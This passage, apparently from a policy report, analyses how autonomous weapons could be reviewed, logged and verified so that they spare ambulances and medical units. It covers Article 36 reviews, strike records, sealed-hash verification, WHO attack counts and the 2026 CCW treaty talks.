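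A review can also comply with Article 36 on paper without protecting anyone. If the reviewer asks only whether the weapon has a protected-target constraint, the developer can truthfully answer yes, whatever the miss rate. More useful requests are harder to answer with a simple yes.

| Request | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The miss rate in each expected situation, including for armoured and unmarked ambulances | A good average that hides a bad result near the front |
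| The target profile, and every object that has triggered it by mistake | Medical vehicles that fit the profile |
| A demonstration with the camera covered, the map missing and the link cut | A weapon that fires when it has no information |
| The names of everyone who can change the threshold, the list or the exceptions | A constraint that a unit can loosen in the field |
| The exact software version, and the changes that would require a new review | An approval that covers software nobody examined |
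| A sample of the records that the weapon keeps | A log that would be useless after a strike |

The reviewer should also see the failed tests. The review team should include a military medic, because a lawyer may not know that ambulance crews sometimes paint over the red cross.

### When the software changes after approval

An approval covers only the software that the reviewer examined. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva has been drafting common rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), its December draft, would have states review any modification with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. But the office that wants the update will often be the one that decides whether the change is significant.

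In the earlier example of a road with 1,000 vehicles, raising the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the number of marked medical vehicles spared from 23 to 19. An engineer could make that change by editing one number in a settings file, so a reviewer who asked only about changes to the program code would miss it.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the rule requires a new review whenever an update raises the miss rate by more than two percentage points. Ten updates that each raise it by half a point could take it from 4 to 9 per cent without a new review. If the army compared each update with the last version a reviewer approved, the fifth would trigger one.

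Learning during use is a harder problem because the weapon changes without anyone issuing an update. Lundgren and Wood argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that a system which learns in real time and may alter its own program almost certainly cannot undergo the testing that armed forces require. The ICRC considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature, because the user can't foresee what will trigger them. It says that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain is like "blind firing".

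A weapon might hit an armoured ambulance and log it as a destroyed troop carrier. If it then learns from its own log, it becomes more likely to classify vehicles of that shape as carriers and repeat the mistake. A fleet of 500 weapons that learned separately would soon run 500 different versions of the software, none of which the reviewer had examined. The December draft would have states ensure that a weapon can't significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention. An army can go further by freezing the software during missions, retraining it at base with labels from inspected wrecks, and submitting the new version for review.

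### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, the US defence department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires a review by senior officials as well as a legal review. The January 2023 version requires developers to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some supervised systems, such as those that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks, are exempt from this approval. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

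The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor specifically requires them to recognise hospitals. How much human judgement is "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the setting, so an officer who approves a six-hour mission in advance may meet the standard. Lundgren and Wood, in a draft dated 3 November 2026, still quote the American definition of an autonomous weapon from the 2023 version, which suggests that no later text had replaced it by then. The directive is internal policy, which the department could change without a treaty or an act of Congress, so a foreign government can't rely on it as a lasting limit.

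### What a strike record has to contain

A review takes place before the weapon is in use, so it can't show what happened on a particular road. Investigators need a record of the strike to find that out.

| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, from first detection until after impact | Whether a person looking at the same data would have recognised an ambulance |
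| Versions of the software and the no-strike list on board | Whether the weapon had the latest corrections |
| Every detector output, with a separate entry for "could not look" | Whether the weapon fired on its most favourable estimate |
| The threshold and exceptions in force | Whether somebody had loosened the veto |
| Overrides and approvals, with names, times and reasons | Who accepted the risk, and what they knew |
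| An inspection of the site afterwards | Whether the weapon hit what it logged |

A loitering munition usually destroys its own recorder when it strikes. An hour of video at ten megabits a second is about 4.5 gigabytes, which a weapon may be unable to send before impact if its signal is being jammed. It could send the numerical data and a few still images first, since they are much smaller. If it can't send anything, the army's only evidence of its own will be the mission order and the wreck.

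The record also has to identify a responsible person. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols for software agents can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. An entry such as "strike authorised: yes" has the same defect, so investigators need the order itself and the name of the officer who signed it.

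#### An accurate log of a dead crew

A log can prove that the weapon applied its rule correctly and still contain no sign of an ambulance. Suppose the muddy ambulance from the opening case is armoured, and the weapon's log has these five entries.

| Log entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|
| No-strike list version 41 checked, no match | The ambulance was moving, so no list could have included its position |
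| Camera working | The camera was pointing at the muddy side |
| Emblem score 0.03, threshold 0.50 | A red cross lay under the mud |
| Vehicle matches target profile | Armoured ambulances share the chassis |
| Strike within mission order | An officer signed the order five hours earlier |

All five entries in the log are true, but they record only what the software computed, and it computed nothing about an ambulance it had not recognised. Tamper-proof storage would only preserve the same entries.

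Investigators have a better chance of recognising an ambulance the detector missed if the army has kept the pictures. A paramedic might notice the raised roof or the rear doors in an image that the detector scored at 0.03. But an army short of storage may keep images only when the detector finds something. On the road with 1,000 vehicles, it would then keep pictures of the 23 medical vehicles the weapon spared and delete those of the 27 it hit. Keeping a random tenth of the other pictures would preserve fewer than three of the 27 on average, with about a 6 per cent chance of preserving none. The army should therefore keep the sensor data from every strike.

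Even complete sensor data may not show whether an ambulance was marked, because a painted cross does not appear in a thermal image. Investigators then need evidence from outside the weapon, such as the ambulance service's dispatch records or an inspection of the wreck.

### Why states can hardly check each other

A government that signs a treaty on protected-target constraints will want to know whether its enemies comply. Under older arms control agreements, inspectors could count missiles, ships or launchers. But two drones may look identical even though only one has a veto, and a technician can switch the veto off without changing how the drone looks.

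Access to the software would help, but states have good reasons to refuse it. An enemy who knows what makes a weapon hold fire can copy that signal onto an ammunition truck. The code may also reveal how well the sensors work. At the expert group's meeting on 4 September 2026, Türkiye said that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code, proprietary technology or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

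An inspection would also go out of date quickly, because the army could install a different version of the software the next day. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved version and compare it with the software on weapons they picked at random, but the comparison is only as trustworthy as the hardware that reports the fingerprint. A demonstration on a test range has a similar weakness, since the state chooses the weapon, the software and the day.

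The damage from a strike doesn't settle the question either, because a wrecked ambulance looks much the same whether the weapon had no veto, had one that someone had switched off, or had one that failed to detect the cross.

### Sealed strike records

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check individual attacks without publishing military secrets. They favoured a ban on autonomous weapons, and wanted states to be able to prove that a person had controlled each attack by a remotely operated one. The method could be adapted to a medical constraint:

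1. The army saves the full record of each strike.
2. A program computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the record.
3. The army sends the hash to a treaty organisation and keeps the record itself secret.
4. If a strike looks suspicious, the organisation asks to see that record and computes its hash again. A match shows that nobody has changed the record since the army sent the code.

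This would appeal to states because they would disclose nothing about most of their strikes. It would also appeal to everyone else because an army would commit to one account on the day of a strike. It couldn't then rewrite that account after a video appeared, as the Israeli military had to do after the Rafah killings.

However, a seal can't show that the record was true or complete when the army sealed it. An officer could delete an image before the program computes the hash. Even an honest record of the muddy ambulance would contain the same five unhelpful entries. Recording hardware that seals data as the sensor produces it would leave less time for tampering, but other states would have to trust the hardware.

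An army could also leave a strike out of its records. If it seals 1,000 records, 20 of them falsified, inspectors who open 100 at random have about an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one false record, though they would still have to recognise it as false. If the army never sealed records of those 20 strikes, no sample could include them. If a counter inside each weapon numbered its strikes consecutively, a missing record would leave a gap in the numbers. Hospitals and ambulance services could also report the time and place of each attack, so that the treaty organisation could look for a matching seal. Investigators could conclude from a missing seal that something was wrong only if they knew whose weapon had struck.

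A state can also refuse to show the record, particularly during a war, and claim that doing so would reveal how good its sensors are. A treaty could allow a few cleared experts to view the record in a secure room. Refusal could count against the state, but a government that has just hit a hospital may prefer being suspected of a violation to releasing a record that proves it.

Blycha and colleagues later proposed entering each AI system in an independent registry that links it to an identified legal person, and checking the system's authority each time it acts. They designed the scheme mainly for commerce and government, and list defence use and participants outside the scheme among its limits. An army would have to trust an outside registry with information about its weapons, and the registry would be an obvious target for spies. Bo recommends tamper-resistant logs for targeting systems.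 These would be easier to introduce because they can stay inside the army, but then other states couldn't read them.

### Counting attacks on health care

People outside the armed forces can check results without access to any weapon. Iraola Iribarren reports in *World's top humanitarian groups sound alarm over 'worsening' attacks on medical care* that the World Health Organization (WHO) recorded 1,348 attacks on medical facilities in 2025, in which 1,981 people died. Sudan accounted for 1,620 of the deaths, followed by Myanmar with 148, the Palestinian territories with 125, Syria with 41 and Ukraine with 19. In the first months of 2026, the WHO recorded another 521 attacks and 408 deaths in 13 countries.

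These numbers can conflict with a reassuring military report. If an army claims that its constraint spares every ambulance, but the WHO keeps recording destroyed ambulances in the area where the weapon operates, the army needs to explain the discrepancy.

The WHO's counts of incidents and victims can't show how autonomous the weapons were, because they don't record whether a person or a program picked the target. Counts of drone incidents can't replace that information. In 2025 the Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition recorded about twelve times as many drone incidents in Ukraine as in Sudan, yet more than four in five of the deaths in the WHO's figures were in Sudan. The two organisations count differently, and one attack on a crowded ward can kill more people than many attacks on empty vehicles.

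A change in the total is also hard to attribute. Suppose autonomous weapons cause 50 more attacks next year while a ceasefire elsewhere prevents 200. The total falls by 150, and the new weapons appear harmless. Local figures are better, but they must be compared with the amount of medical work being done. If attacks on ambulances in one district fall from 40 to 20 because drivers have stopped going out, and journeys have dropped from 10,000 to 2,000, the rate has risen from four to ten attacks per 1,000 journeys.

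### The treaty talks of 2026

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so one government can block a new protocol.

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report with elements for a possible instrument, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the group's Dutch chair listed the contents as a definition, the application of humanitarian law, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. The group recommended that the CCW's review conference endorse these elements and decide by consensus how to continue.

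#### What the drafts covered

The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems prohibited using these weapons to attack civilians and civilian objects. It did not mention medical units, medical personnel, the wounded or the protective emblem. Its general requirement to comply with humanitarian law would cover them, but a programmer or reviewer who worked from the specific prohibitions would find nothing about military medics, who are not civilians.

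The group weakened or removed some passages in its final week. The chair deleted a paragraph on manufacture and related matters because delegations could not agree on how binding its wording should be, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. The December draft had said only that states "should" conduct weapon reviews. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, objected in March that Article 36 already legally requires them. By 4 September the paragraph on reviews said "must", but Türkiye declared that each state would conduct them according to its own obligations, so the stronger word may change little for a state outside the Protocol.

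The definition also matters for ambulances. Lundgren and Wood quote it as covering systems that can find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without the operator taking part in those steps. In the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore be covered even if its maker called that mode secondary.

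But the chair also distinguished between a class of targets and a specific group that the attack's planners have identified, such as a particular formation. The definition covers a weapon that selects its own targets from among all troop carriers, but it may not cover one that an officer sends against an identified column. Armoured ambulances often travel with such columns, so an army could describe a strike on an ambulance as an attack by an ordinary weapon on a group that an officer had chosen.

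#### What governments decided in November

The review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

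The United States welcomed much of the September text. Its delegate thought it a robust enough basis for further talks and mainly wanted it to state existing law accurately. But in November the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

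Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, and support for one had been growing. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states in August that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, and more than 95 that spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference, as Anews reports. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. This support was not enough under the consensus rule. The Assembly could start its own negotiations without consensus, but a treaty negotiated there would bind only the states that joined, and the main military powers might stay out.

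Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had wanted a faster process, with a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others. Afterwards, Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreed mandate a "significant achievement" because it keeps a binding treaty possible.

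Until at least 2028, then, protection depends on existing law, national reviews and whatever limits armies set for themselves.

### Recognise ambulances, or keep the weapon away from them

The experts could write a rule for protecting medical services in two ways. They could require autonomous weapons to recognise protected people and objects and hold fire, which is the approach behind the vetoes and emblems engineers have proposed. Or they could restrict what the weapons may attack and where.

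The ICRC wants the second kind of rule. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. The rest could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Each operation would also be limited in duration, area and scale, and a person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene or switch it off.

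The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends the limit on targets by appealing to stable status. A warship or a military radar is much less likely than a borrowed bus to have changed status by the time of the strike. The December draft would have restricted the weapons to "military objects" within a defined perimeter, and the ICRC cites that clause as an earlier version of its own limit. By July 2026 the draft no longer included the limit. The ICRC asked for it back, along with a ban on weapons that a person's presence can trigger. It argues that such weapons would also endanger wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers.

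| Question | Recognise protected targets | Limit targets and places |
|---|---|---|
| What does an inspector need? | The software, the sensors and test results for each situation | The permitted target types, and where and when the army used the weapon |
| Can an army evade the rule overnight? | Yes, with an update that nobody outside can see | Yes, but each strike in a town leaves evidence there |
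| What can the army say after hitting an ambulance in a town? | "The detector made an honest mistake" | Nothing that excuses using the weapon there |
| Which medical services remain exposed? | Any that the detector fails to recognise | Those that travel with the troops |
| What does the army give up? | Some lawful targets, because of false alarms | Most autonomous attacks in populated areas, and all those on people, buildings and borrowed vehicles |

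The ICRC's limit on targets and places is easier to check than a recognition rule. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys an ambulance on a busy street. Under a recognition rule, investigators would have to show that the detector was worse than the treaty allowed, which takes hundreds of trials with software they can't obtain. Under the ICRC's limit, they would have to show only that the weapon was autonomous and that its user sent it to a place with civilians. They could establish the place from photographs and witnesses. Proving autonomy would still be difficult without wreckage, as the drone attack in Zaporizhzhia showed, and the target profile would be hidden in software. An army might also dispute whether a half-abandoned village counted as a place with civilians.

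The same limit rules out more military uses. On the road with 1,000 vehicles, it would keep the weapon from hitting any of the 50 medical ones, but also from attacking the 950 that were lawful targets. The army might then attack with artillery or with soldiers, who also make mistakes, and the rule does not guarantee that these would hit fewer ambulances. This is the best argument for the recognition approach, and it has the same basis as Wood's comparison of the drone with the bomb. To support it, an army would have to measure the miss rates of both the weapon and the alternative on the same road.

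The limit also has a gap that particularly affects medical services. Military medics and wounded soldiers are not civilians, and an army field hospital is not a civilian object. A battlefield with no civilians left could meet the ICRC's condition and still contain dozens of armoured ambulances. If the permitted targets include armoured vehicles, the weapon may attack these ambulances because of their shape. The treaty could close most of this gap by also requiring that no medical units or transports be present, and by excluding any vehicle type that armies also use as an ambulance. Radars and incoming missiles would remain permitted targets, but many troop carriers would not.

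States could also combine the two approaches by requiring a veto on weapons that already operate within the limits. An ambulance that strayed into the area would then have another chance of being spared. The treaty would have to state that a veto never justifies a larger area or a longer list of targets, because armies will otherwise ask for both as soon as their detectors improve.
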